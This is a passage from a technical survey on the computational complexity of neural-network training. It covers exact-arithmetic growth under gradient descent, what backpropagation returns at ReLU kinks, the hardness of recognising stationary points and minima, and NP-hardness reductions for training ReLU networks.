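The theorem covers a single step, and its bound does not extend to long runs. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in its input, but it contains products of weights from different layers. After an exact step, each new weight contains products of old weights, and the next step multiplies those products again. In the proof's notation, one step can turn the common denominator D into D^(2m+2). The total bit length is still polynomial for a fixed number of steps. If the number of steps T grows with the problem, the bound contains the factor (2m + 2)^T, which is exponential in T.

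A network with two weights shows that growth of this kind does occur. Let f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x), with the single training example (1, 1), half the squared error and step size ¼. Start both weights at ½. While w₁ is positive the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which treats the two weights alike, so they stay equal. Writing w for their common value, each step replaces it as follows:

new w = w − ¼ (w² − 1) w = (5w − w³) / 4.

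| Steps taken | Weight | Binary digits after the point | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 5 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.690 | 17 | 0.137 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 53 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.914 | 485 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.9965 | 118,097 | 0.00002 |
| 20 | 0.999997 | 6,973,568,801 | 0.00000000002 |

The number of digits after T steps is 2 · 3^T − 1. To see why, suppose that w = a/2^b with a odd. Then the new weight is

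(5a · 2^(2b) − a³) / 2^(3b+2).

The numerator is an even number minus an odd one, so it is odd and nothing cancels. The number of digits therefore grows from b to 3b + 2 at every step.

Gradient descent works very well in this example. The weight rises steadily towards 1, where the loss reaches its global minimum of zero, and in the later steps the remaining distance roughly halves each time. But computing the run exactly is infeasible, because the weight after 20 steps takes almost 7 billion binary digits to write out, even though its limit takes only one.

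Growth this fast needs at least two layers of trainable weights. In the earlier run of the one-weight network, which started at 0.5, the weight gains only one binary digit per step. The network's loss is quadratic on each side of the kink, so each update multiplies the weight by one constant and adds another.

### Short numbers, unpredictable runs

A run can be very hard to predict even when its weights never become long numbers. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) constructs such runs for a version of gradient descent that uses one example at a time and cycles through the examples in a fixed order.

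Chatziafratis and colleagues' main theorem concerns soft-margin support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. It shows that deciding whether the first weight ever becomes positive, given the examples and with all weights starting at zero, is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most researchers believe that it is much larger. Chatziafratis and colleagues extend the construction to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss.

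In the construction, a weight of 1 stands for "true" and a weight of −1 for "false". With step size 1, an example (x, y) adds yx to the weights if y(w·x) is less than 1 and leaves them unchanged if y(w·x) is greater than 1, so each example works as a conditional instruction. The table shows two examples that together swap true and false. Both have label 1 and a nonzero input only for the weight being swapped.

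| Weight before | After the example with input 4 | After the example with input −2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (false) | 3 | 1 (true) |
| 1 (true) | 1 | −1 (false) |

Other short sequences of examples copy a value or combine two values, and these are enough to build any logical circuit. One pass through the data runs the circuit once, and the next pass runs it again on its own output. Repeated passes can therefore carry out any computation that fits in polynomial memory. The weights never need more than polynomially many bits, so each step is fast, but the answer may appear only after exponentially many steps. If PSPACE is larger than P, no algorithm can always find that answer in polynomial time.

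The kink in the loss is essential to this. In ordinary least squares the loss is quadratic in the weights, so each update multiplies them by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. A chain of such updates can't simulate a logical circuit. Repeatedly squaring the matrix for one pass also gives the effect of a million passes in a few dozen matrix multiplications. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that the exact entries of the matrix then grow so quickly that the multiplications become slow, and that limited precision avoids the problem.

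The examples and their order are constructed, and the question is about the sign of one weight during training, not the loss. In the support vector machine examples, the weights end up close to the best ones, while their small movements carry out the computation. So the theorem rules out a general method for predicting training in detail, but it gives no reason to think that training ends badly.

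### What rounding changes

Rounding after each operation keeps the number of digits from growing. A floating-point format keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, so T steps take T times as long as one step. But rounding changes the computation, so it can stop in a different place than the exact computation would.

Suppose that a program trains the network with two weights by computing each new weight exactly and then rounding it to the nearest eighth. Starting at 4/8, the weights move to 5/8, 6/8 and then 7/8, where they stay. The exact update from 7/8 gives about 0.926, which is closer to 7/8 than to 1, so it is rounded back to 7/8. With k binary digits after the point, for any k of at least 3, the run stops at 1 − 2^(−k), although the exact gradient there is not zero. With 24 digits, the weight misses the minimum by less than one part in ten million, which hardly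 matters, but with 8 digits it misses by 0.4%.

Training systems guard against losses of this kind. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe the common practice of mixed precision, in which most values have 16 bits but the master copy of the weights and the running sums have 32. When gradients have 16 bits, software often also multiplies the loss by a large factor before backpropagation so that small gradient entries don't round to zero.

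Rounding also makes backpropagation fast for polynomial activations, because it keeps the numbers short, but the hard questions about the exact gradient remain hard. According to Bürgisser and Jindal, computing even a few correct leading digits of a straight-line program's nonzero result is equivalent to PosSLP, so a polynomial-time method for either problem would give one for the other. If PosSLP is hard, then no choice of rounding can guarantee the right sign in polynomial time on every polynomial network. Rounding can also produce a wrong sign in a ReLU network when large positive and negative contributions almost cancel, but an exact computation can then find the sign in polynomial time.

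### Smooth activations and exploding gradients

Many networks use smooth activations that are neither polynomials nor piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Doron-Arad and Mossel do not classify the exact versions of these activations, but they do cover the versions that software runs, which typically approximate the function by a formula or a table and then round. If an activation always returns a binary fraction of at most k bits, with k polynomial in the size of the problem, then the length of the numbers does not build up from layer to layer. One forward and one backward pass take polynomial time, provided that the activation and the rule for its slope are fast to compute.

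A rounded function is a staircase whose slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so the exact gradient of a rounded network would be useless for training. Software therefore needs a separate rule for the slope, and it uses the slope of the smooth curve. Backpropagation then returns an approximation to the gradient of the smooth network.

Even t² satisfies the condition if software rounds its output and caps it at some maximum. Real training uses rounded computations, for which polynomial and piecewise-linear activations are both fast. This weakens Doron-Arad and Mossel's suggestion that the contrast between the two may help explain why piecewise-linear activations are so attractive, because their results concern exact computation.

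Doron-Arad and Mossel also offer their hardness theorem as a perspective on exploding and vanishing gradients, where gradients in deep networks become extremely large or small. The connection is loose, as they partly acknowledge, because the problem in practice is the size of the numbers, not the difficulty of computing their digits. Gradients can also explode in ReLU networks despite the polynomial bound. Doron-Arad and Mossel plotted the size of the first layer's gradient against depth for randomly initialised networks, with the weights of every layer scaled up by a factor of 3. The gradient grew with depth for both ReLU and t², but much faster for t². They present the plot as an illustration, not a test of the theorem.

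A chain of 100 ReLU units shows the difference between a number's size and its length in bits. If every weight is 3 and the input is 1, the derivative of the output with respect to the first weight is 3^99, or about 1.7 × 10^47. This number is short in the bit model, with 157 binary digits. But the largest finite number in the standard 32-bit floating-point format is about 3.4 × 10^38, so the derivative overflows to infinity. If every weight is 1/3, the derivative is about 6 × 10^(−48), which rounds to zero in the same format, so gradient descent does not change the first weight.

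## What backpropagation returns at kinks, and whether a point can be recognised as a minimum

The polynomial bounds on backpropagation's running time hold for every setting of the weights, including those where a unit's sum lies exactly at a kink, but they don't guarantee that the result is a gradient. At a kink, the loss may have no gradient, or it may have one that differs from what backpropagation returns.

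### Where the chain rule fails

The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, because the first term gives x when x is positive and the second gives −(−x) = x when x is negative. Its slope is therefore 1 everywhere. But at x = 0, backpropagation returns 0 under the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at its kink, because both terms are multiplied by 0.

The chain rule assumes that every step of a computation has a derivative at the point in question, but neither ReLU(x) nor ReLU(−x) has one at x = 0. Backpropagation treats both as inactive there, whereas exactly one is active at every other x.

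An error like this can stop training. Suppose x is a trainable weight w, the target output is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The loss is then ½(w − 1)², a smooth parabola with gradient −1 at w = 0. Backpropagation returns −1 × 0 = 0 there, so gradient descent that starts at w = 0 never moves.

The result also depends on how the program computes the function. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, compare several programs that all compute x. They report that TensorFlow and PyTorch, two widely used libraries for training networks, returned the first three values in the middle column below.

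| Program for x | Result at x = 0 with kink slope 0 | Kink slope that gives the correct result, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | any |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10x − 9(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) | 10 | 1/2 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x) | 0 | (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618 |

If backpropagation uses slope s for ReLU at its kink, it returns 2s for the second program and s² + s for the fourth. No single s makes both equal to the correct derivative, 1, so changing the slope can't make the chain rule hold at kinks in general.

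### Three generalised gradients

Mathematicians have several substitutes for the gradient at a kink. Each one is a set of vectors, and a point counts as stationary if the set contains zero.

The Clarke subdifferential at w contains the limit of every convergent sequence of gradients taken at differentiable points approaching w, together with all weighted averages of those limits. Its members are called Clarke subgradients.

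The Fréchet subdifferential of the loss at w is the set of slopes of linear functions that equal the loss at w and do not exceed it nearby, apart from an error that shrinks faster than the distance to w. Every local minimum is Fréchet stationary, meaning that this set contains zero, because a constant function equal to the loss at the minimum does not exceed the loss nearby.

The Clarke and Fréchet subdifferentials differ at a sharp peak. Both |t| and −|t| have slopes of −1 and 1 on the two sides of zero, so their Clarke subdifferential at zero is [−1, 1]. The Fréchet subdifferential at zero is also [−1, 1] for |t|, but it is empty for −|t|, because no straight line through the peak stays on or below the graph on both sides.

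The one-weight network shows the same thing. Its gradient is w − 1 to the right of zero, which tends to −1 as w approaches 0, and w + 2 to the left, which tends to 2. The Clarke subdifferential at w = 0 is therefore [−1, 2], which contains 0 even though the point is a local maximum. No Fréchet subgradient exists there, because a line of slope g through the point would need g ≤ −1 to stay below the loss on the right and g ≥ 2 to stay below it on the left.

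Neither set describes what backpropagation computes, because, as Purdue University's *Automatic Differentiation Can Produce Wrong Gradients* explains, the sum rule for Clarke subdifferentials is only an inclusion. Every Clarke subgradient of f + g is a Clarke subgradient of f plus one of g, but such a sum need not be a Clarke subgradient of f + g. For example, ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) both have the Clarke subdifferential [0, 1] at zero, so the sums of their subgradients fill [0, 2], but the two functions add up to x, whose only Clarke subgradient is 1.

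Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels introduced conservative gradients in 2020 to describe what training software does. A conservative gradient assigns a set D(w) to every w, and its defining property concerns motion along a path w(t). At almost every time t,

dL/dt = v · w′(t) for every v in D(w(t)).

Any member of the set must predict how the loss changes along the path, except during a set of times with zero total length. The definition also requires the sets to be non-empty, to be bounded near each point, and to contain the limits of members of neighbouring sets.

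The interval [0, 2] passes this test at the kink of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A path that crosses x = 0 at nonzero speed is there only for an instant, and the definition does not require the equation to hold at that instant. A path that stays at x = 0 has zero speed, so both sides of the equation are zero whatever v is.

One function can have many conservative gradients. For a ReLU network, the relevant one contains every value backpropagation could return if each slope at a kink could be any number from 0 to 1. In the one-weight network at w = 0, the two examples have errors −1 and −2, inputs 1 and −1, and slopes s₁ and s₂. Backpropagation therefore returns −s₁ + 2s₂, which ranges over [−1, 2]. The table compares the sets at w = 0.

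| Function | Clarke | Fréchet | Conservative gradient of backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-weight loss | [−1, 2] | empty | [−1, 2] |
| \|t\| | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| −\|t\| | [−1, 1] | empty | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | {1} | {1} | [0, 2] |

### What the output is guaranteed to be

Bolte and colleagues prove that the output of backpropagation always lies in a conservative gradient of the function and equals the true gradient at almost every input. The exceptions have zero volume, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1.

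The possible errors are also limited to certain directions. In *The structure of conservative gradient fields*, Lewis and Tian (2021) show that every conservative gradient of a semi-algebraic function consists of Clarke subgradients plus vectors perpendicular to certain surfaces. A function is semi-algebraic if its graph can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, when backpropagation is applied to ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + y, the x-entry can be wrong only on the line x = 0. The y-entry, which gives the slope along that line, is always the correct 1.

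A set of zero volume can still matter in practice. Someone may initialise a weight to exactly 0. A unit's sum is also exactly 0, whatever its other weights are, if its bias is 0 and all its inputs come from inactive units.

Kakade and Lee's algorithm computes a true Clarke subgradient with a similar amount of computation. It picks a random direction, and at each kink it follows the branch that the program would take after a tiny step in that direction. The backward pass then uses the slopes of those branches. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, a step to the right activates only the first ReLU and a step to the left only the second, and either way the algorithm returns 1. For the one-weight loss at w = 0, it returns −1 or 2, and gradient descent with either value leaves the local maximum.

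The algorithm takes at most 6 times as long as computing the function, measured by the longest running time among nearby points because different branches may take different times. It returns a Clarke subgradient with probability 1, provided that the program's library implements nonsmooth functions in a suitable way. At each branch, a first-order approximation must be enough to determine which side a small step lands on. Implementing ReLU by testing whether x ≥ 0 satisfies this condition. Testing whether x³ ≥ 0 computes the same function but violates the condition, because x³ has zero slope at x = 0.

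For ReLU the condition is easy to meet, but Bolte and colleagues call it very strong for programs in general and note that it can be hard to check. They conjecture that no equally fast method can compute a Clarke subgradient for every program. Existing deterministic methods can take up to about p times as long as evaluating the function, where p is the number of inputs.

### Weights that are machine numbers

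The earlier theorems guarantee that backpropagation is correct at almost every setting of the weights, meaning all except a set of zero volume. But a computer can represent only finitely many settings, which together have zero volume. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, point out that backpropagation could therefore be wrong at every one of them without contradicting those theorems.

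They construct a program for which this happens, and a simpler variant shows the idea. Let M be the finite set of machine numbers, and let A be any constant. Consider

x + A · Σ [(x − c) − ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(c − x)], summed over all c in M.

Each bracket is zero for every x, so the function is x and its slope is 1. At a machine number x, both ReLUs in the bracket with c = x are at their kink. Backpropagation assigns slope 0 to both, so the computed slope of the bracket is that of x − c, which is 1. The other brackets contribute 0, so the result is 1 + A. With A = −3, backpropagation returns −2, which has the wrong sign, at every number the machine can store.

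Real networks don't look like this, and Lee and colleagues prove that backpropagation makes no such errors in a large class of them. Their main theorem covers networks in which every unit has its own trainable bias. Wherever the output of such a network on a given input is differentiable in the weights, backpropagation returns the exact derivative, whether the weights are real numbers or machine numbers and whatever slope is chosen at the kink.

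The proof changes one unit's bias while holding all other parameters fixed. Suppose the unit's sum lies exactly at the kink. Changing the bias moves the sum across the kink without changing any earlier unit. If the network's output depended on this unit to first order, the network's output would have a kink too. So if the network's output is differentiable, its derivative with respect to the unit's output must be zero, and it doesn't matter which slope backpropagation multiplies by that zero.

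Lee and colleagues show that at the remaining settings, where the output has no derivative, backpropagation returns a Clarke subgradient if the slope at the kink is 0 or 1. For these networks, the ordinary algorithm therefore computes one deterministically and efficiently.

They also bound how common these settings are. For a ReLU network with biases, the fraction of representable settings at which the output has no derivative is at most the number of units divided by the number of machine numbers. With a million units and 32-bit weights, this is about one setting in 4,300. With 16-bit weights, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. The bound applies to a single input, and summing it over ten thousand training examples gives more than 1 even with 32-bit weights. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding errors in the forward and backward passes.

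The result extends to the loss on a whole training set when backpropagation uses the usual slope of 0 at kinks. To see this, suppose we lower every bias slightly, by much more in each layer than in the layer before. Every sum that was exactly 0 then becomes negative on all examples at once, because the drop in a unit's own bias outweighs any change in its inputs. With no unit at a kink, backpropagation is exact, and it uses the same slopes as at the original setting. As the shift shrinks to 0, these exact gradients approach the original output, which is therefore a Clarke subgradient. Small changes to the direction of the shift make no difference, so if the loss has a gradient at the original setting, the output must equal it.

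Backpropagation's output can be a Clarke subgradient and still not help reduce the loss. If we add biases to the first example, it becomes ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂), and we again start all the weights, now three, at 0. When both biases are slightly negative and x is smaller in absolute value than either, both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero, so zero is now a Clarke subgradient at the starting point. If the target is 1, increasing x alone would still reduce the loss, as before, but gradient descent does not move from the starting point.

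Convolutional layers apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image, and they usually share one bias across those positions instead of having a separate bias for each unit. Lee and colleagues show that errors can then occur at differentiable points, but the fraction of settings with an error or a missing derivative obeys the same bound for fully connected and convolutional ReLU layers. They also give conditions that a program can check efficiently at a particular setting. *What does automatic differentiation compute for neural networks?* (Park, Chun and Lee, 2024) extends the analysis to networks with max-pooling and reports that practical networks satisfy its sufficient conditions for a correct result.

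### Why kinks can be hard to recognise

For a smooth loss, a program can stop training when the gradient is close to zero. This test can fail when the minimum is at a kink. For example, the slope of |t| is −1 or 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so the gradient does not shrink as gradient descent approaches it. A reliable stopping rule would have to examine all the slopes around a point, and a small ReLU network can have exponentially many.

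Even deciding whether a kink exists can be NP-hard. Bolte and colleagues prove this by building a ReLU network from an instance of 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses with three terms each.

1. Give each logical variable a real number xᵢ, where positive stands for true and negative for false. The negated variable becomes −xᵢ.
2. Replace each clause by the ReLU of the largest of its terms. This is positive exactly when at least one term is true.
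3. Let F(x) be the smallest of the clause values. It is positive exactly when every clause is true.

ReLU units can compute the maxima and minima, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). A shortened example with two terms per clause is "a or b, and not-a or not-b". It becomes

F(x₁, x₂) = min(ReLU(max(x₁, x₂)), ReLU(max(−x₁, −x₂))).

The point (1, −1) corresponds to the satisfying assignment "a true, b false". Both clause values there are 1, so F = 1. At (1, 1), the second clause value is 0, and so is F.

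F is always 0 at the origin. If no assignment satisfies the formula, F is 0 everywhere and has no kink. If some assignment does, F rises linearly from the origin in the corresponding direction and never goes below 0 in the opposite direction, so it has a kink there. A fast test for differentiability would therefore solve 3-SAT. The same construction shows that it is NP-hard to find two different Clarke subgradients, or the only one if there is just one. All the fixed weights are −1, 0 or 1, so the difficulty does not come from long numbers.

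The corresponding task takes polynomial time for the conservative gradient of backpropagation. Bolte and colleagues reduce it to finding a path through a graph. In the conservative gradient, the slope at each kink can vary independently, whereas the Clarke subdifferential allows only combinations of slopes that occur at nearby points, and those combinations are hard to find.

The variables xᵢ in this proof are inputs to a network with fixed weights. They become trainable weights if a constant input of 1 passes through a first layer with weights xᵢ and the later layers stay fixed. If every unit also had a trainable bias, the problem would become easy. All sums are 0 at the origin, so changing the bias of the last ReLU would reveal a kink whether or not the formula has a solution. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for the output on a single input. With a bias on every unit,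 the output has a kink exactly when some unit's sum is at its kink and the backward pass assigns a nonzero derivative to that unit's output, so one run of backpropagation is enough to check.

### Local minima and stationary points

Tian and So (2025), in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, study how hard it is to recognise a minimum or a stationary point of a piecewise-affine function, which is a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. One of their results concerns co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Testing whether a point is a local minimum of a piecewise-affine function is in co-NP, because a direction in which the function decreases proves that the point is not a minimum. A polynomial-time algorithm for a co-NP-hard problem would imply P = NP, as it would for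 an NP-hard problem.

| Question about a given point | Polynomial of degree 3 or less | Polynomial of degree 4 or more | Piecewise-affine function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it a local minimum? | polynomial time | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Is it stationary? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-hard (Clarke) |

Tian and So proved the results in the last column. Local minima of a smooth function can be hard to recognise, but its stationary points are easy to recognise. The second row shows that stationary points of piecewise-affine functions are hard to recognise too, even approximately. For any fixed ε below ½, it is NP-hard to decide whether some Clarke subgradient has length at most ε.

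Tian and So use other constructions, but we can explain both results with the network F. The network −F is never positive. If the formula has no solution, −F is 0 everywhere, so the origin is a local minimum. If the formula has a solution, −F decreases from the origin in the corresponding direction, so the origin is not a local minimum. Recognising local minima is therefore as hard as showing that a formula has no solution.

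For Clarke stationarity, add one more variable t and use

G(x, t) = t/2 + max(−F(x), −|t|/2).

If the formula has no solution, the maximum is always 0, so G is t/2 and its gradient has length ½ everywhere. If there is a solution, we can choose x in its direction, with F(x) greater than ½, and t = 1. Around that point the maximum equals −t/2, so G and its gradient are both zero. Shrinking x and t together doesn't change the slopes, so there are points with zero gradient arbitrarily close to the origin, and zero is a Clarke subgradient at the origin. The condition on ε comes from the gap between the two gradient lengths, ½ and 0.

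Tian and So also show that recognising Clarke stationary points is NP-hard for the training losses of convolutional networks. These results are about checking whether a given point is stationary, and don't settle how hard it is to find one.

### Few variables and many pieces

The hard cases above need many variables. With only a few, a program can list all the flat pieces that meet at the point and check each one. Yuhan Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, examines how much having few variables helps. Let d be the number of variables and s the length of the function's description in bits. If the function is written as a maximum of minima of affine functions, listing the pieces takes about s^(cd) time for some constant c. This is polynomial for each fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. A running time such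 as 2^d · s² would be much better, because d would not appear in the exponent of s.

Ye gives strong evidence that no algorithm achieves this. The proof starts from k-Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. Ye numbers the vertices from 1 to N and places vertex v at the point (v, v²) on a parabola. The direction (2v, −1) identifies vertex v, because no other vertex lies as far in that direction. The function has k blocks of two variables, and the direction of each block selects a vertex.

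The function is a maximum of penalty terms, one for each pair of blocks and each pair of vertices that cannot belong to the same clique. A term is never positive, and it is 0 if the two blocks select its forbidden pair. If the graph has no k-clique, every choice of directions includes a forbidden pair, so the function is 0 everywhere and the origin is a minimum. If there is a k-clique, pointing the blocks at its vertices makes every term negative, so the function falls below 0. The k-clique problem thus reduces to testing whether one point is a minimum of a function of only 2k variables.

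The known algorithms for k-Clique also have exponents that grow in proportion to k. If this growth is unavoidable, no test for local minimality or approximate Clarke stationarity can have an exponent that grows more slowly than d. Ye notes that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not rule out the assumption that it is unavoidable.

The construction also works as the training loss of a small convolutional network with ReLU and max-pooling, where there is one training example and the only trainable weights are those of a single filter without a bias. So the difficulty doesn't require a deep network or many trainable weights, though it does require an elaborate fixed part. The difficulty also depends on how the input describes the function. Ye shows that the tests take polynomial time if the function is the difference of two maxima and the input lists every linear function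 in both.

### A fast test for one hidden layer

Many trained networks end up near kinks, so hardness there would matter in practice. However, for networks with one hidden layer, *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) gives a test that is usually fast. It applies when the loss is convex and twice differentiable in the network's output, as squared error is. Given a setting of the weights, the test identifies a local minimum, finds a direction in which the loss falls, or reports a second-order stationary point. In the last case, neither slopes nor curvature reveal a way down, but the point may still not be a minimum.

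A training example is a boundary example for a hidden unit if it makes the unit's sum exactly 0. Each boundary example splits the possible weight changes into two halves, one where the unit becomes active on that example and one where it becomes inactive. With M boundary examples there can be 2^M regions, each with its own gradient. Yun and colleagues avoid examining each region separately by assuming that, for d inputs, no d + 1 training examples lie on a common hyperplane. With two inputs, this means no three examples lie on a line.

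To see how this helps, consider one hidden unit and change its incoming weights and bias slightly. Let tᵢ be the resulting change in its sum on boundary example i, and let cᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output on that example. The test first checks Clarke stationarity by solving a convex optimisation problem, which looks for slopes sᵢ between 0 and 1 that make the gradient zero. If such slopes exist, the first-order change in the loss is

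Σ cᵢ (ReLU(tᵢ) − sᵢtᵢ).

The expression in brackets is (1 − sᵢ)tᵢ for positive tᵢ and sᵢ|tᵢ| for negative tᵢ, so it is never negative. Under the assumption about the data, the unit can have at most d boundary examples, and a suitable change of its weights can give the tᵢ any values. The sum is then non-negative in every direction exactly when each term is non-negative. Testing this takes two checks per boundary example, one for each sign of tᵢ, so 2M checks are enough, instead of one for each of the 2^M regions.

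If three boundary examples do lie on a line, the terms can no longer vary independently. Suppose that the second example is halfway between the other two, that c₁ = 1, c₂ = −2 and c₃ = 1, and that all sᵢ are 0. The second term alone is negative whenever t₂ is positive. But t₂ must equal (t₁ + t₃)/2, so the full change is

ReLU(t₁) + ReLU(t₃) − ReLU(t₁ + t₃),

which is never negative. Separate checks would report a way down that doesn't exist. When many terms depend on each other, a program may have to examine their combinations, and the reductions from 3-SAT and k-Clique exploit this.

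Yun and colleagues call their assumption mild because real data contain noise. It fails if the dataset contains exact duplicates, or if one input, such as a corner pixel, is zero in more than d examples. Their lemma also omits an exception for a unit whose incoming weights and bias are all zero. Every training example is then a boundary example for that unit, and the assumption no longer makes the tᵢ independent.

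The last step of the test examines curvature in directions where the loss is flat to first order. If every first-order check on the boundary examples is strictly positive, solving one quadratic problem is enough, and this is fast. Otherwise, each further quadratic problem can take time proportional to p³ + L³2^L, which is exponential only in L. Here p is the number of weights and L is the number of boundary examples with a check that is exactly zero.

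Yun and colleagues measured M and L in 280 training runs on random data. They counted an example as a boundary example if a unit's sum on it was within 10⁻⁵ of zero at the end of the run. In the largest setting, with 1,000 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10,000 examples, M averaged about 1,058. That allows up to 2^1058 regions, but the test needs only about 2,100 first-order checks. L averaged 0.9 in that setting and did not exceed 3 in any run. They left out wide networks whose loss came close to zero, because L was hard to estimate there.

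A positive result establishes only a local minimum, which may be a bad one, like w = 1 in the one-weight network.

The test also requires a point exactly on the kink, which a training run almost never reaches. For |t|, it would recognise t = 0 but not t = 0.000001. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) addresses this for networks with one hidden layer by moving the weights to a nearby point that has the same active, inactive and boundary examples as the suspected stationary point, then testing that point. This method gives the right answer if the run has come close enough to a stationary point and the chain rule for Clarke subdifferentials holds exactly there. The paper also gives a simple, efficiently checkable condition that determines when the chain rule is exact.

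## Reductions showing that the lowest training loss is hard to find

Once we know the lowest training loss, we can compare it with a given threshold γ to decide whether any weights have a loss of at most γ. This decision problem is NP-hard even for a network consisting of a single ReLU.

### From set cover to a single ReLU

Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* by a reduction from set cover. Given a list of elements, some subsets of that list and a number k, the set cover problem asks whether some k of the subsets together contain every element. This problem is NP-hard, so it is enough to convert each instance, in polynomial time, into a training set and a loss threshold such that some choice of weights meets the threshold exactly when k of the subsets contain every element.

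This example has four elements, numbered 1 to 4, and three subsets, A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} and C = {2, 3}. A and B together contain every element, but no single subset does. The network, f(x) = ReLU(w·x), has no bias. Its weights are a, b and c, one for each subset, and two helpers, u and v. A subset weight of −1 means the subset is chosen, and 0 means it is not. The helpers u and v should equal 1 and a small number ε, here 0.001.

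All inputs are 0 or 1, so each training example adds up some of the weights. The table lists the examples for k = 2 and their outputs when the weights are a = b = −1, c = 0, u = 1 and v = ε.

| Example | Sum entering the ReLU | Target | Output | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Element 1 | u + a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Element 2 | u + a + c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Element 3 | u + b + c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
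| Element 4 | u + b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subset A | v + a | ε | 0 | ε² |
| Subset B | v + b | ε | 0 | ε² |
| Subset C | v + c | ε | ε | 0 |
| First helper | u | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second helper (k + 1 = 3 copies) | v | ε | ε | 0 |

An element's example has output 0 if a chosen subset cancels u, and each chosen subset costs ε². The threshold is kε². Choosing A and B gives a loss of 2ε², or 0.000002, which just meets it. (Manurangsi and Reichman add up squared errors without the factor ½, which only rescales the threshold.)

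The weights could also take values other than 0 and −1, so the proof has to show that no such values keep the loss within the threshold when the original problem has no solution. Suppose some weights have a loss of at most kε².

1. The helper u must be close to 1, or its own example would cost too much.
2. The helper v must lie strictly between 0 and 2ε. Outside that range each of its k + 1 copies would cost at least ε², which exceeds the threshold.
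3. Count a subset as chosen if its weight is at most −v. Its example then has output 0 and costs ε², so there are at most k chosen subsets.
4. Every element belongs to a chosen subset. Otherwise all the subset weights in its sum would be above −2ε, the sum would be close to 1, and the example would cost about 1.

A loss of at most kε² therefore yields a cover with at most k subsets. For k = 1 our instance has no such cover, so no weights bring the loss down to the threshold ε². The general proof makes ε smaller as the number of subsets grows, so that step 4 still works. The proof does not depend on the losses being tiny, because multiplying all the targets by 1,000 would raise the threshold for k = 2 from 0.000002 to 2.

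Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss in about 330 arithmetic operations, six for each of the 5 weights on each of the 11 examples. But if some version of gradient descent always reached the global minimum of a single ReLU's loss in polynomially many steps, each taking polynomial time, it would solve set cover in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So unless P = NP, every version whose steps take polynomial time fails on some datasets, either by stopping above the minimum or by taking too many steps.

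*Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) extends the same idea to larger networks. Santanu Dey, Guanyi Wang and Yao Xie independently proved that training a single ReLU is NP-hard.

### Perfect fits and few inputs

A single ReLU is hard to train only if it cannot fit the data perfectly. The fit is perfect exactly when the weights w satisfy w·x = y for each example with a positive target y, and w·x ≤ 0 for each example with target 0. These conditions form a linear program, which polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

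Even a perfect fit is hard to find with two ReLUs. Data are called realisable by a network if some choice of its weights gives zero loss on them. Manurangsi and Reichman proved, by a reduction from 3-SAT, that it is NP-hard to decide whether data are realisable by a sum of two ReLUs. Goel and colleagues proved the same for every fixed number of ReLUs, two or more, using the problem of colouring points with k colours so that none of the given groups of points has only one colour.

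The network has one ReLU per colour and one input per point. A positive weight from a point to a unit means that the point has that unit's colour. There are two kinds of training examples:

- For each point, an example has input 1 for that point, 0 for the others, and target 1. A perfect fit needs at least one unit with a positive weight for the point, so every point gets a colour.
- For each group, an example has input 1 for all its members, 0 for the others, and target 0. A perfect fit needs the members' weights to add up to zero or less in every unit. If all members had the same colour, their weights in that colour's unit would all be positive, and so would their sum.

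Suppose a group contains one red point, p, and two blue points, q and r. The red unit gets weights of 1, −3 and −3 for p, q and r, and the blue unit gets −3, 1 and 1. The sums for the group are −5 and −1, so both units output 0, as the target requires. Each point alone gives an output of 1. The argument depends on the network adding the two units' outputs, so Goel and colleagues include further examples that force both output weights to be positive.

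These reductions need one input per subset or point, so they don't settle whether training is easier with few inputs. Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, show that training a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even with two inputs and a loss threshold of zero, if the number of hidden units can grow with the dataset.

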